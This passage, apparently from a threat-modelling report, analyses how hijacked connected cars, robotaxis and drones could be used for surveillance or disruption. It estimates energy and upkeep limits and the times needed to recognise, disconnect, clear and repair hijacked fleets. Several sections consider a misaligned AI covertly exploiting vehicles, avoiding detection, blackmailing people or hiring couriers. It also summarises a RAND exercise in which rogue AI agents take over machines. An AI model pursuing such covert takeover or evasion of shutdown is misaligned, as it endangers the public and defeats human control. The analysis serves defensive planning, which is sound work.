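No customer's data leaked in this case. Within two weeks, by 1 October, BYD's engineers had reproduced the flaw and were preparing an over-the-air update, according to *BYD Australia Answers Four Corners Shark 6 Hacking Claims* (Zurvas, 2026), a blog post that strongly favours BYD. The company did not say when owners would receive the update.

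Other makes have similar weaknesses. The team that turned the steering wheel of a Nissan Leaf in 2025 also tracked the car and recorded conversations inside it, according to Electrek (2025). That demonstration also involved a single car.

### Why covert access can last

An attacker who openly takes over a car has only the energy already in it, because the owner will not refuel a car being used as a weapon. If the takeover is covert, the unsuspecting owner keeps charging the car, repairing it and parking it somewhere safe, and usually keeps paying for its internet connection. Robotaxi companies likewise charge and clean their vehicles every day, and a docked drone recharges between flights.

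A misaligned AI with no depots or workshops of its own could therefore use other people's without their knowledge. Cars often stay on the road for more than ten years, so energy and upkeep don't practically limit how long an intruder could use one to watch people.

The main limit is detection. A driver may notice a strange request on the screen, or a company may notice unusual traffic leaving its network. Spying that sends more data is easier to notice. An hour of compressed speech is roughly 10 megabytes, while an hour of fairly low-quality video is nearly 1,000. A location report is tiny by comparison, and the car sends it to the manufacturer anyway. In the Volkswagen case, detection depended on a whistleblower.

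An intruder can also lose access by chance, before anyone suspects a break-in, if a routine update removes the flaw or the owner sells the car or cancels its internet service.

Even brief access to a back end can reveal years of movements, because companies store old records. Volkswagen's data was exposed for months, but many of the records went back much further, according to Notebookcheck. The status messages with the coordinates came to 9.5 terabytes, which would take about 21 hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. Cutting off the intruder afterwards would not recover the copy, so the harm to the drivers could last far longer than the intruder's access.

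The copied data would lose some of its value over time. A car's current position is out of date within hours, but its usual overnight parking place may stay the same for years.

Companies can limit this harm by storing less detailed location data. Flüpke and Kreil criticise Volkswagen for failing to shorten the coordinates. A thief could have learned where the owners of 468,721 cars probably lived, but could have placed the other 338,636 cars, whose coordinates were less precise, only within an area about the size of a city.

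### What information alone cannot do

Information has physical effects only when people or machines act on it. An AI that knew where every police car in a city was parked could not move any of them with that knowledge alone.

An AI might use location data to blackmail people into doing physical work that it could not do itself. heise online mentions that someone with the Volkswagen data could have found drivers who regularly stopped at a brothel, a prison or an addiction clinic. But victims can refuse or go to the police, so an AI that relied on blackmail would risk exposure with every person it approached.

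Coverage is also patchy because it depends on where owners go. Europe has more than 250 million cars, so the Volkswagen data covered roughly one in 300, and only those whose owners had signed up for online services. The data also located cars rather than people, and family members may share a car. A car's cameras can film a street only while the car is there, and a small drone can film a place only during the short flights its owner makes.

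An intruder could send a robotaxi or docked drone to fill a gap in coverage, but the operator's records would show an unexplained trip, which might reveal the intrusion. Openly using the fleet as a weapon would be even riskier.

Acting on secret information can also reveal how someone obtained it. When the Allies read German ciphers in the Second World War, they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft to "find" a ship before attacking it, so that the Germans would blame the aircraft. If somebody kept anticipating police movements, the police would look for a leak. But they might take a long time to suspect the cars, because phone companies, app makers and employees could all have revealed the same movements.

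### Phones and fixed cameras

For most people, a phone reveals much more than a car does, because it goes indoors with them and holds their messages, contacts and photographs. Fortify Labs accepts that phones pose a much greater privacy risk than cars.

Phone location records are also available on a larger scale. In 2019 The New York Times obtained a file of more than 50 billion positions from the phones of about 12 million Americans, roughly 4,000 per phone over several months. The Volkswagen files held about a quarter as many per car over two years. The phone data came from a company that collected it through ordinary apps, and such companies sell location data.

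An AI that wanted to watch a building would probably learn more from a fixed camera already pointing at it than from passing cars, because the fixed camera records the building all day. In March 2021 hackers gained access to the live feeds of about 150,000 security cameras made by the American company Verkada, including cameras in hospitals and jails. Like a car manufacturer's back end, Verkada's systems gave access to many customers at once.

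Cars might add most to the surveillance of people who are careful with their phones. Intelligence staff may have to leave their phones outside secure rooms, but many still drive to work, and the Volkswagen data showed where they parked. Conversations in the car are also vulnerable to eavesdropping. UniSC's *Are our cars spying on us?* reports that a deputy head of ASIO, Australia's domestic security service, advised politicians and public servants not to discuss classified matters in "any vehicle, whether it's connected or not".

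## How long fuel, batteries and upkeep last

An owner who doesn't know a machine has been hijacked keeps charging and maintaining it, so a hijacker can spy through a car for years. Once the hijacker uses the machine openly, the owner stops doing this. The machine then has only the energy left in its battery or tank, and nobody cleans its sensors or repairs its punctures.

Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long hijacked vehicles and drones could keep running. Operators publish little about how much energy their vehicles use, so most of the figures are round assumptions about typical machines. Two accidental disruptions in San Francisco in 2026, a traffic jam on 4 July and a flood on 18 November, provide some evidence from real robotaxis.

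### An electric car's energy budget

A self-driving electric car uses power even when it stands still, because its computers and sensors stay on and need cooling. Driving uses a further amount for every kilometre. The time until the battery is empty is therefore

t = E / (P + c × v)

where E is the energy in the battery, P is the standing load (the power the car uses when stationary), c is the energy it uses per kilometre and v is its speed.

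An electric car with a 75 kWh battery, a common size for a family car, and a standing load of 1.5 kW can stay parked with everything switched on for 75 / 1.5 = 50 hours. Driving at 30 km/h and 0.2 kWh per kilometre takes another 6 kW, so the battery lasts 75 / 7.5 = 10 hours and the car covers 300 km. At 100 km/h, the battery would last about three and a half hours.

The standing load is the least certain of these figures. MIT researchers studying emissions from self-driving cars assumed 840 watts for the computer alone, and sensors and cooling would add to that. If the true load were 3 kW, the battery would last only 25 hours with the car parked, but still more than eight hours with it driving.

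A 2022 test by the magazine Car and Driver suggests that 50 hours is about right. The magazine's staff left a Tesla Model 3 heating its cabin on a freezing night and estimated from the drop in charge that a full battery would last about 45 hours. An empty robotaxi would not need to heat its cabin, but its computers could use about as much power.

Few cars in a working fleet have a full battery at any given moment. If their charge were spread evenly between 20 and 90 per cent and they drove at 30 km/h, a hijacked fleet would shrink gradually, with the first car stopping after two hours and the last after nine.

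These limits are much longer than the hour or so Waymo took to suspend rides during the December 2025 power cut. In an overt attack, defenders might well cut off the intruder before many batteries ran low, so energy limits matter most if the defenders fail.

### Flat batteries on 4 July 2026

Some of Waymo's robotaxis ran out of charge in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. More than 100,000 people had gathered on the waterfront for fireworks, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo has nearly 4000 cars on the road*, and the streets jammed when they tried to go home. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of Waymo cars stuck in the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge was closed for the fireworks, which made the traffic worse.

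Waymo said congestion caused some of its cars to run out of battery power (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). Crews had to tow several of them away, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026).

Press accounts don't include how many cars ran flat or how much charge they had at the start of the evening. A car standing still for five hours with a load of 1.5 kW uses 7.5 kWh, a tenth of a 75 kWh battery. Even a load of 4 kW would use only about a quarter. The cars that ran flat were therefore probably already low on charge, and the jam kept them from reaching a charger.

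*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that several hours passed before Waymo employees and the fire department got the cars out of the way. One resident reported sitting in traffic for two hours, according to Popa, and Entrepreneur mentions people who were stuck behind robotaxis for more than three hours.

Flat batteries explain only part of the trouble. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor wrote that Waymo's cars were struggling with the crowds and traffic even before the fireworks began. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, and Philip Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a robotaxi without communications cannot get help from remote staff. He added that Waymo has only a few dozen such staff, too few to free 100 cars at once.

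### Why a flat battery does not end a roadblock

A machine that follows someone or patrols a street is useless to an attacker once its battery runs out, but one that only has to be in the way needs no energy. On 4 July, cars with flat batteries blocked traffic just as well as those that still had charge. The mayor's letter describes robotaxis immobilised in traffic lanes and public shuttle buses caught in the gridlock behind them.

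A parked car can therefore obstruct a road for more than 50 hours if nobody moves it, and a flat battery makes it harder to move. Most of the robotaxis that stopped during the December 2025 power cut later drove on by themselves. A car with a flat battery cannot do that even if its operator has regained full control, so a crew has to tow or charge it, and towing capacity is limited.

When the battery runs out, control time ends, but effect time may become longer. The attacker can also no longer adapt, for example by moving a car to another street after police open a detour. The car stays where it stopped, and the road is clear once a crew removes it.

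Surveillance falls between these two cases. A parked car that films its surroundings needs power for its cameras and computers but not for driving, so it could keep working much longer than a car on patrol. If it recorded only occasionally, it might last for days. Once its power ran out, it could no longer record, but it might still block a lane.

A small drone can disrupt an airport only while it is flying, or while people believe it is. Once it has landed, it makes a poor obstacle because anyone can pick it up.

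### Petrol cars and diesel trucks

The same arithmetic works for fuel. Suppose a petrol car has a 50-litre tank and burns 0.8 litres an hour when idling and 8 litres per 100 km in slow traffic. A long-haul diesel truck might carry 800 litres and burn 3 litres an hour when idling and 50 litres per 100 km in a city. These are round figures for vehicles with full tanks, and individual models vary widely.

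| Vehicle | Energy on board | Standing still with engine or systems on | Moving at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric car | 75 kWh | 50 hours | 10 hours |
| Petrol car | 50 litres | about 60 hours | about 20 hours |
| Diesel truck | 800 litres | about 11 days | about 50 hours |

Car and Driver also tested a petrol car, a Hyundai Sonata, on the same freezing night. The magazine estimated that a full tank would keep the engine idling for about 52 hours, which is close to the figure in the table.

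The vehicles that can run longest are mostly the hardest for an intruder to drive, because nearly all petrol cars and diesel trucks need a person at the wheel. A few companies operate self-driving diesel trucks, mainly in Texas, but these are a tiny share of the trucks on the road. An intruder also could not necessarily keep a car idling for days, because in many cars with remote start, the engine shuts off after 10 or 20 minutes unless somebody gets in with the key.

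When a petrol car's engine is off, its modem runs on the 12-volt battery that also starts the engine. Many manufacturers program the modem to shut down after several days without driving so that the battery does not go flat. The attacker can then no longer send the car commands, though a car left across a road would still be an obstacle.

Refuelling is harder to automate than charging. Companies have tested robots that put petrol into cars, but at almost every filling station a person has to lift the nozzle. A hijacked truck with a full tank might run for days, but after that the attacker would need someone to refill it.

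### Keeping a drone in the air

Drones run out of energy much sooner. Suppose a drone flies for 40 minutes and then charges for 80. It spends only 40 minutes of every two hours in the air, so keeping one drone up continuously takes three. In general the number required is

N = (F + C) / F

where F is the flight time and C is the charging time, rounded up to a whole drone.

A drone spends part of each flight travelling. If it needs five minutes to reach the place it is watching and five to return, only 30 minutes of each two-hour cycle are useful, and the number of drones needed for continuous coverage rises to four. Wind and cold also shorten flights.

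If nobody charges the batteries, each drone can fly only once. Three drones flying one after another would cover two hours. Most consumer drones could not fly even once unless somebody took them outside and switched them on.

Automated docks make the rotation easier. DJI says its Dock 3 charges a drone from 15 to 95 per cent in 27 minutes, and that the drone can fly for up to 54 minutes. At those rates, two docked drones could keep one in the air nearly all the time in good weather.

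Wear eventually stops the drones too. Drone batteries generally last a few hundred charges. In the three-drone rotation, each drone flies 12 times a day, so it would use 300 charges in 25 days. Someone would then have to replace the batteries, and would probably have had to replace damaged propellers sooner.

### The people who do the upkeep

A robotaxi fleet needs depot staff to plug in the cars, clean the cabins and sensors, change tyres and look for damage. Without them, some faults would stop a car at once and others would take months to affect it.

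An open door is among the quickest ways to immobilize a robotaxi. The car normally will not drive off if a passenger leaves a door open, and many models have no motor to close it, so the car could be stuck until someone shuts it. In early 2026 Waymo confirmed that it was paying food-delivery couriers from DoorDash to close the doors of its cars in Atlanta.

Dirt can also make a robotaxi slow down or stop if it badly obscures a sensor, but this takes longer. Many robotaxis have small wipers or sprays for their cameras and laser sensors, but these cannot remove everything, and the washing fluid runs out. How soon the dirt becomes a problem depends mostly on the weather. In a dry city, the sensors could stay clean enough for days.

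Tyre wear hardly matters in an overt hijacking. A car driven 300 km a day would take more than five months to wear out a set of tyres that lasts 50,000 km. A puncture or a collision could still disable the car on the first day, and the attacker would have no mechanic to repair it.

An attacker controlling a whole fleet would therefore lack charging before any other upkeep. A determined AI might try to hire people to charge the cars, since the Atlanta arrangement shows that workers will do small jobs for robotaxis through an app. This might work while the hijacking remained secret. Once it was widely reported, however, few couriers would knowingly plug in a hijacked car, and each job would reveal a car's location to a stranger.

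### Automatic charging and the off switch

Companies are trying to make electric cars recharge without a person to plug them in. Tesla announced in 2024 that its Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, would charge wirelessly. Other firms sell robot arms that plug in a parked car. Nio, a Chinese carmaker, has thousands of stations where machines swap an empty battery for a full one in a few minutes.

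If such equipment became common, a hijacked car could in principle recharge without human help, and a single charge would no longer limit how long it could operate. For now, most chargers need a person to connect the cable, and many also need a valid account before they supply power.

Automation does not stop the owner from switching off the electricity. Staff at a depot can open a circuit breaker, the charging company can usually disable its chargers remotely, and the local utility can disconnect the site. An intruder might interfere with the charging company's software, but a hand-operated breaker does not depend on it.

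A robotaxi fleet uses so much electricity that its usual supply would be hard to replace. A robotaxi that drives 250 km a day and keeps its systems on for 20 hours needs about 80 kWh. Entrepreneur puts Waymo's fleet at nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas. At that rate, the fleet would use about 320,000 kWh a day, roughly as much as 10,000 American homes. The cars charge at a limited number of sites, and the operator knows their addresses.

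The December 2025 power cut showed this dependence. Waymo told the regulator that it began returning cars to the depot at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. Two hours later, remote staff started to fall behind on requests from cars at dark traffic lights. Mass Transit describes a widely shared video of Waymo cars sitting with their indicators on outside a depot in the Mission District.

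A car that had just finished charging when the chargers were switched off would still have enough power for up to 50 hours of standing or 10 hours of slow driving. Switching off the chargers would therefore prevent driving more reliably on the second day than on the first.

The same applies to drone docks, which need mains electricity and usually an internet connection. If someone switches off a dock while its drone is flying, the drone can finish that flight but can't recharge there for another. A dock at a remote site might have its own solar panels or backup battery, so someone might have to go there to shut it down.

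### The flood of 18 November 2026

Bad weather can stop a robotaxi long before its battery runs out. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and water came up through the manholes on Oak Street. At about 10:20 am, a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still usable, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*.

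Several Waymo cars were apparently stalled on Oak Street that morning. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger spent an hour and a half in a robotaxi that pulled over about ten times as it came to flooded streets. He could no longer reach customer support, and guessed that too many people were calling at once. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) also describes several cars causing traffic jams because they could not get through the water.

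Waymo reduced its fleet before the storm, then paused the service at around 11 am, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents based on press reports. The service was still paused at 3 pm. The register also lists a second car, disabled at another junction, but does not give the cause.

These accounts attribute the stoppages to flooding and do not mention flat batteries, so the cars on Oak Street might have had plenty of charge and still been unable to move. An intruder who sent hijacked cars into floodwater might disable them too, and would have no workshop in which to dry out or replace the electronics. The stranded cars could still obstruct other people, as happened on 4 July.

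An operator can also take its cars off the streets before bad weather arrives. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that when more storms approached five days later, Waymo stopped its San Francisco service at 4 am and gave no date for restarting it. Someone who hacked the fleet that morning would probably have found most of the cars parked at depots. The cars might have had full batteries, but staff would have been close enough to switch them off or block the exits.

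## How people disconnect, remove and repair hijacked machines

When hijacked cars are in traffic rather than at a depot, people have to recognise the attack, cut the attacker's connection, clear the vehicles off the road and fix the flaw that let the attacker in. No operator is known to have done all this for a hijacked fleet, so the best available estimates of how long it takes come from breakdowns, a truckers' protest, a hack by researchers and ordinary software repairs. In those cases, stopping a fleet took about an hour, clearing the streets took hours or days, and fixing a flaw took from a day to more than a year.

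### Recognising an attack

People on the street can easily see an overt attack, but the operator may need time to realise that scattered reports have a common cause. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, traffic lights began to fail at about noon. When the San Francisco Chronicle asked Waymo about its service at 4 pm, the company replied that its cars were still serving the city, according to Mass Transit.

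The backlog of requests for remote help built up from about 5 pm. SFMTA records that an ambulance crew set out at 5:14 and met a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff called the company's hotline at 5:28, and at 5:55 they were still asking when a Waymo team would arrive. Waymo suspended service at about that time. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the company should have done so as soon as its cars ran into trouble. He blamed an "operational management failure" and saw no sign that the cars' software had failed.

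Waymo has since set up an automatic alert for sudden rises in requests from cars at dark traffic lights, according to its filing. An intruder in the back end might be able to suppress such an alert, but could not stop people on the street from complaining. The city identified 42 incidents that day, 32 of them through calls to 311, its non-emergency line.

Covert intrusions take much longer to notice. The median time from break-in to discovery was 11 days in the 2024 cases investigated by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google.

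An operator may also mistake an attack for a fault, since a row of stationary cars looks the same in both cases. It can stop the fleet before it knows the cause, because stopping is a sensible response to either.

### Cutting the connection

An operator that controls its own fleet can withdraw it quickly. Waymo suspended its San Francisco service about an hour after the backlog began, and during the November 2026 flood it did so about 40 minutes after one of its cars blocked Oak Street. The day before that flood, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that Waymo had stopped driving on freeways nationwide after a ban in California. It had been using freeways in five areas, three of them outside California.

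Waymo gave these orders through systems it still controlled. If an intruder had taken over the back end, staff could not be sure that the cars would receive or obey their commands. They would have to disconnect the servers or ask the mobile phone company to block the cars' data.

Governments would face a much larger task if an attack reached many companies' machines at once. Smith and colleagues describe a RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency, based on such an attack. In the scenario, someone attacks self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, officials learn that AI agents were responsible and have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

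RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, a group played the president's senior national security advisers. All four groups wanted to shut down the dangerous machines but questioned whether the United States could do this on a large scale. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable or how the government would coordinate with the companies that made and ran them, some of which would be abroad.

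Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, because a compromised machine might not respond to a remote command. Two groups discussed the security and civil-rights problems of putting such switches in many products. If officials could operate the switches over a network, an intruder might learn to do so too.

The groups also disagreed about what to do while they did not know who was attacking. They wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan if China was responsible, but they wanted China's help locking down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. They found some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and planning how to neutralise dangerous vehicles and drones.

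The exercise cannot show how long a shutdown would take, because RAND wrote the attack in advance and nobody tried to switch anything off. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the others were researchers. But the officials came from several departments and some had held very senior posts, so their doubts are fairly good evidence that the government had no well-known plan in 2025.

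The real task is easier than the groups feared, for two reasons. One company generally controls each robotaxi fleet and can stop it without waiting for the government. Ordinary connected cars can be blocked more easily through mobile carriers than through carmakers, because three carriers provide nearly all mobile service in the United States, while dozens of brands sell cars there. Blocking cars at the network would also cut off their emergency-call buttons and navigation, so officials would probably want to block only particular brands or kinds of network traffic.

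### When a disconnected car stops in the road

A person can usually keep driving a connected car without its internet link, but disconnecting a robotaxi may leave it stopped in a traffic lane, as in Wuhan.

Driverless cars sometimes stall partly because of cautious design. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that its cars sometimes entered a "fail state" and paused for extended periods because stopping was the safest response to uncertainty.

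Even without an attacker, a stop that staff order deliberately can leave a car stuck. At a hearing recorded in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023), Cruise reported that its field staff had retrieved 177 stuck cars between 1 January and 18 July 2023. In about 17 per cent of cases, or roughly 30 cars, remote staff had been too cautious and ordered a minimal-risk stop too early. These early stops stranded about one car a week from a fleet of a few hundred.

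During the December 2025 power cut, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. An operator can do this only while it has a trusted link to its cars.

How soon the operator should cut the link depends on what the attacker is doing. If cars are hitting people, the operator should cut it at once, because a car stopped in a bad place is far less dangerous than a moving one. If the attacker is only reading data, the operator might spend a few minutes parking the cars first, although the attacker could use that time to do something worse.

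With today's fleets, cutting the link at once is usually safer than waiting, even if it turns out to be unnecessary, because the stopped cars could block particular streets but not a whole city. A sudden stop would be much more disruptive in a city with 10,000 robotaxis, unless the cars could park themselves without remote help.

Since July 2026, California's emergency services have been able to send robotaxi companies an electronic notice of an area that their cars must leave or avoid. The notice reaches the cars through the company's own systems, so it would not help much if an intruder controlled those systems.

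### Clearing the streets

On an ordinary day, a robotaxi company can usually retrieve a stuck car quickly. In August 2023, Cruise and Waymo reported average retrieval times of 10 to 14 minutes. San Francisco's fire, police and transport officials gave a less favorable account. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023) reported that incidents in the city's records lasted from minutes to hours. Both accounts can be true, because a few very long delays hardly change the average of many short ones.

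According to SFMTA, firefighters whose way is blocked by a robotaxi first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through a microphone on the outside of the car. If the company's staff cannot move the car remotely, they can release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it. Nicholson and colleagues point out that an officer directing traffic cannot safely leave a junction to have this conversation about one car.

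The procedure takes far longer when many cars stop at the same time, because everyone needs the same remote staff. During the power cut, one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo, mostly on hold. Another was still waiting 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to keep away from a burning building. Dispatchers were also receiving about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day.

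Retrieving the cars that could not keep driving took hours. At 8:24 pm, about two and a half hours after the suspension, Waymo's co-chief executive texted the mayor that all the locations he had reported were clear, but staff were still finding new ones. Tow truck operators said they had been towing Waymo cars for hours before service resumed the next afternoon, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

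A simple formula shows how the number of crews limits the speed of a larger clearance:

T = N × t / K

Here N is the number of stalled cars, t is the time a crew spends on each car, including travel, and K is the number of crews. Suppose a city has 20 crews. Towing a car to a storage yard and returning might take 45 minutes, while moving it to the kerb and driving to the next one might take 10.

| Stalled cars | Towing each to a yard | Moving each to the kerb |
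|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 4 hours | under 1 hour |
| 829 | about 31 hours | about 7 hours |
| 2,500 | about 4 days | about 21 hours |

These figures are rough, because the crews would have to work in the jams the cars had caused. But they could reopen many streets long before moving every car, since removing one badly placed car can be enough.

During a snowstorm in February 2011, drivers abandoned several hundred cars on Lake Shore Drive, a major road along Chicago's waterfront. The city took about a day and a half to dig them out, tow them and reopen the road. This is close to the table's estimate for towing 829 cars, although snow slowed the crews.

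Heavy trucks take longer because they need special tow trucks, and a city may have only a few. Florida pays towing contractors a bonus for reopening the lanes within 90 minutes of being told to start clearing a serious truck crash, which suggests that this is hard even for well-equipped crews. Small drones don't need to be towed.

### What the drivers added in Ottawa

Vehicles can block streets for weeks if people stay with them. In late January 2022, protesters against COVID-19 vaccine rules drove hundreds of trucks and other vehicles into the centre of Ottawa, Canada's capital. They parked in front of Parliament and on the surrounding streets, and stayed for just over three weeks.

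Supporters brought the drivers food and fuel. When police began seizing fuel in the second week, people carried fuel cans, many of them empty, so officers could not tell who was really delivering fuel. Some drivers made their trucks harder to tow. Police said that about a quarter of the trucks had children in them, which made it dangerous to use force.

The towing companies that worked for the city refused to help. City officials said the companies feared losing the truckers' business, and some had received threats. On 14 February the federal government declared a national emergency, which gave it the power to force towing companies to work. A public inquiry later heard that police had found willing drivers before the declaration. During the clearance, tow truck drivers covered their faces and their companies' names.

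Police cleared the streets quickly once they moved in. The main operation began on 18 February with officers from across the country. By 20 February they had made 191 arrests and towed about 80 vehicles, or roughly 27 a day, and many other drivers had left on their own. The trucks' weight therefore accounts for only a few days of the three-week blockade, which lasted that long mainly because the authorities spent most of the time negotiating, gathering officers and deciding what to do about the people.

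Fuel also mattered mostly for keeping the drivers warm, and a truck with nobody in it needs no heating. Even a full tank would have kept a truck idling for only about half of the protest, so the drivers needed deliveries to stay warm in the Canadian winter.

Hijacked vehicles would have no drivers to refuse orders, frighten towing firms or bring in supplies. Police could break a window or drag a vehicle away without hurting anyone, once they were sure it was empty and would not move. The operator would want its vehicles back and would probably pay for towing. A blockade of hijacked vehicles of the same size would therefore probably last days, unless passengers were trapped inside or people came out to defend it.

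### The Jeep hack and recall of 2015

Removing a hijacked vehicle does not repair the flaw that let the attacker in. The best-known repair of such a flaw followed an experiment by the American security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek. In July 2015 they took partial control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired magazine, was driving it at 70 miles per hour near St Louis. Greenberg knew they would interfere with the car, but not how.

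From Miller's house, about 10 miles from the Jeep, the hackers turned on the cold air, changed the radio station, raised the volume and ran the windscreen wipers. Then they disabled the transmission, so the accelerator stopped working and the Jeep slowed to a crawl on a motorway overpass with no hard shoulder while a truck came up behind it. Later, in an empty car park, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep rolled into a ditch. They could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse.

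Miller and Valasek could reach the Jeep from far away because its entertainment system was connected to Sprint's mobile phone network. They estimated that up to 471,000 vehicles on the road had the same weakness. They told Chrysler about their work in October 2014, about nine months before Wired published the story.

The company, by then called Fiat Chrysler, released a patch on 16 July 2015. Owners had to install it themselves from a USB stick or take the car to a dealer. Wired published Greenberg's article on 21 July. Two days later, Sprint blocked the traffic the attack needed. On 24 July, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States and began posting USB sticks to their owners. The company said it knew of no real attack that had used the flaw.

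Within two days of the article, Sprint's block protected every affected car on its network, including those whose owners ignored the recall. The recall required more than a million owners to act. US regulators estimated at the time that about a quarter of all recalled vehicles went unrepaired. If the Jeep recall matched that rate, about 350,000 vehicles never received the patch and had only the block to protect them.

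The block seems to have worked. When Miller and Valasek hacked the Jeep again in 2016, they could turn its steering wheel at speed, but only with a laptop plugged into the car.

The case also shows that publicity can speed up a response. Fiat Chrysler took about nine months to release a patch after a private warning, but Sprint's block and the recall came within three days of a frightening article. An overt attack on real drivers would presumably create even more urgency.

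### Repairs on servers and repairs in vehicles

A company can repair its own servers without involving vehicle owners. Subaru fixed its flaw within a day, while KARR took 18 months to release an update that owners still have to install. Motivation also matters, as the repeated lockouts of Li Auto owners in Russia showed.

Over-the-air updates have narrowed this gap since 2015 by letting a company send new software to a whole fleet. Three days after the San Francisco power cut, Waymo announced such an update to help its cars deal with dark traffic lights, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo was still rolling it out on 5 January.

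A fast repair may solve only part of a problem. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May 2026 because some had driven into floodwater (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). When San Francisco flooded six months later, its cars stopped in front of the water, which was much safer for passengers but still blocked the road.

Remote repair also fails if the machine can no longer receive it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not start properly, so people had to repair them by hand. Getting 97 per cent of them running again took about six days. If an attacker damaged the software that lets cars receive updates, mechanics would have to visit the cars or tow them to workshops, which would take much longer than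 repairing office computers.

Companies are often slow to patch flaws, even those that attackers are already using. The financial research firm Moody's found a median delay of 87 days for such flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Attackers are quicker, with 71 per cent of exploitation beginning within a week of a flaw's disclosure, according to the security company Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). These figures describe software in general, and a carmaker whose vehicles were crashing would move faster than the median company. But they suggest that many of the systems around a fleet, such as those of its suppliers, will have known weaknesses at any given time.

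### Whether AI speeds up the repair

AI has made it much easier to find software flaws, but repairs have not kept up. On the CyberGym test, language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

The clearest figures come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to let security researchers and software companies use its strongest models to find and fix flaws. Anthropic publishes a register of flaws in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analysed the register in November and counted 5,276 flaws after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries. The register marked 217 of them as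 fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers and had yet to report the remaining 193.

By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that Anthropic's total of possible flaws rose by nearly 12,000 between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

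The main delay is human checking. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. The company now lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, which moves some of the work to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 34 of the reports he received. He rejected 19 as not security flaws and confirmed six as minor.

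The register probably understates the number of repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the register marks as fixed. Some of the duplicates may be flaws that someone else had already found and repaired. Most of the unfixed flaws may never matter, since VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the 442.

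None of these figures measures repairs to vehicles, but they help to separate two effects of AI. Before an attack, AI probably increases the number of weaknesses that somebody knows about and nobody has fixed, and an attacker needs only one that works. After an attack, engineers have one urgent flaw to find, and AI could help them find it and write a patch within hours. They would still have to test the patch on real vehicles, because a mistake in braking or steering software could kill people. AI also does little for cars that need an owner or a mechanic to install the patch.

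### Attacks on the response itself

All these times apply only if people can phone one another, tow trucks come when called and update servers work. A capable attacker might disrupt all three while using the vehicles.

The San Francisco power cut was a mild, accidental version of this. It knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, Axios reports, and the fire department received 58 per cent more calls than on an average day. This slowed the response, but Waymo still withdrew its fleet that evening. However, most of the city had power, and nobody was trying to make things worse.

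A company can suffer badly when its repair tools depend on the system that has broken, as Rogers did in Canada in July 2022. A faulty change to its network cut off more than 12 million customers, some of whom could not call the emergency services. Rogers' engineers lost access to their own network controls and many of their phones. According to an independent review for Canada's telecoms regulator, they took about 14 hours to find the cause. Most customers had service again within about a day.

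Towing firms would be harder to stop all at once, because a city usually has many small ones and a winch works without the internet. Disrupting their phones and dispatch software would reduce the number of crews at work. If this cut the 20 crews in the earlier example to five, towing 100 cars would take about 15 hours instead of about four. An attack on update servers would delay the permanent repair, but the vehicles could stay parked in the meantime, as Baidu's did for months after the Wuhan failure.

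An attacker that disrupted every part of the response could extend it from hours to days. To prolong it further, the attacker would have to keep breaking into phone companies, towing firms and carmakers as each recovered. Many fallbacks are also simple. Police and fire services have their own radios, utilities can send someone to open a circuit breaker, and a company can give its emergency staff phones on a second network.

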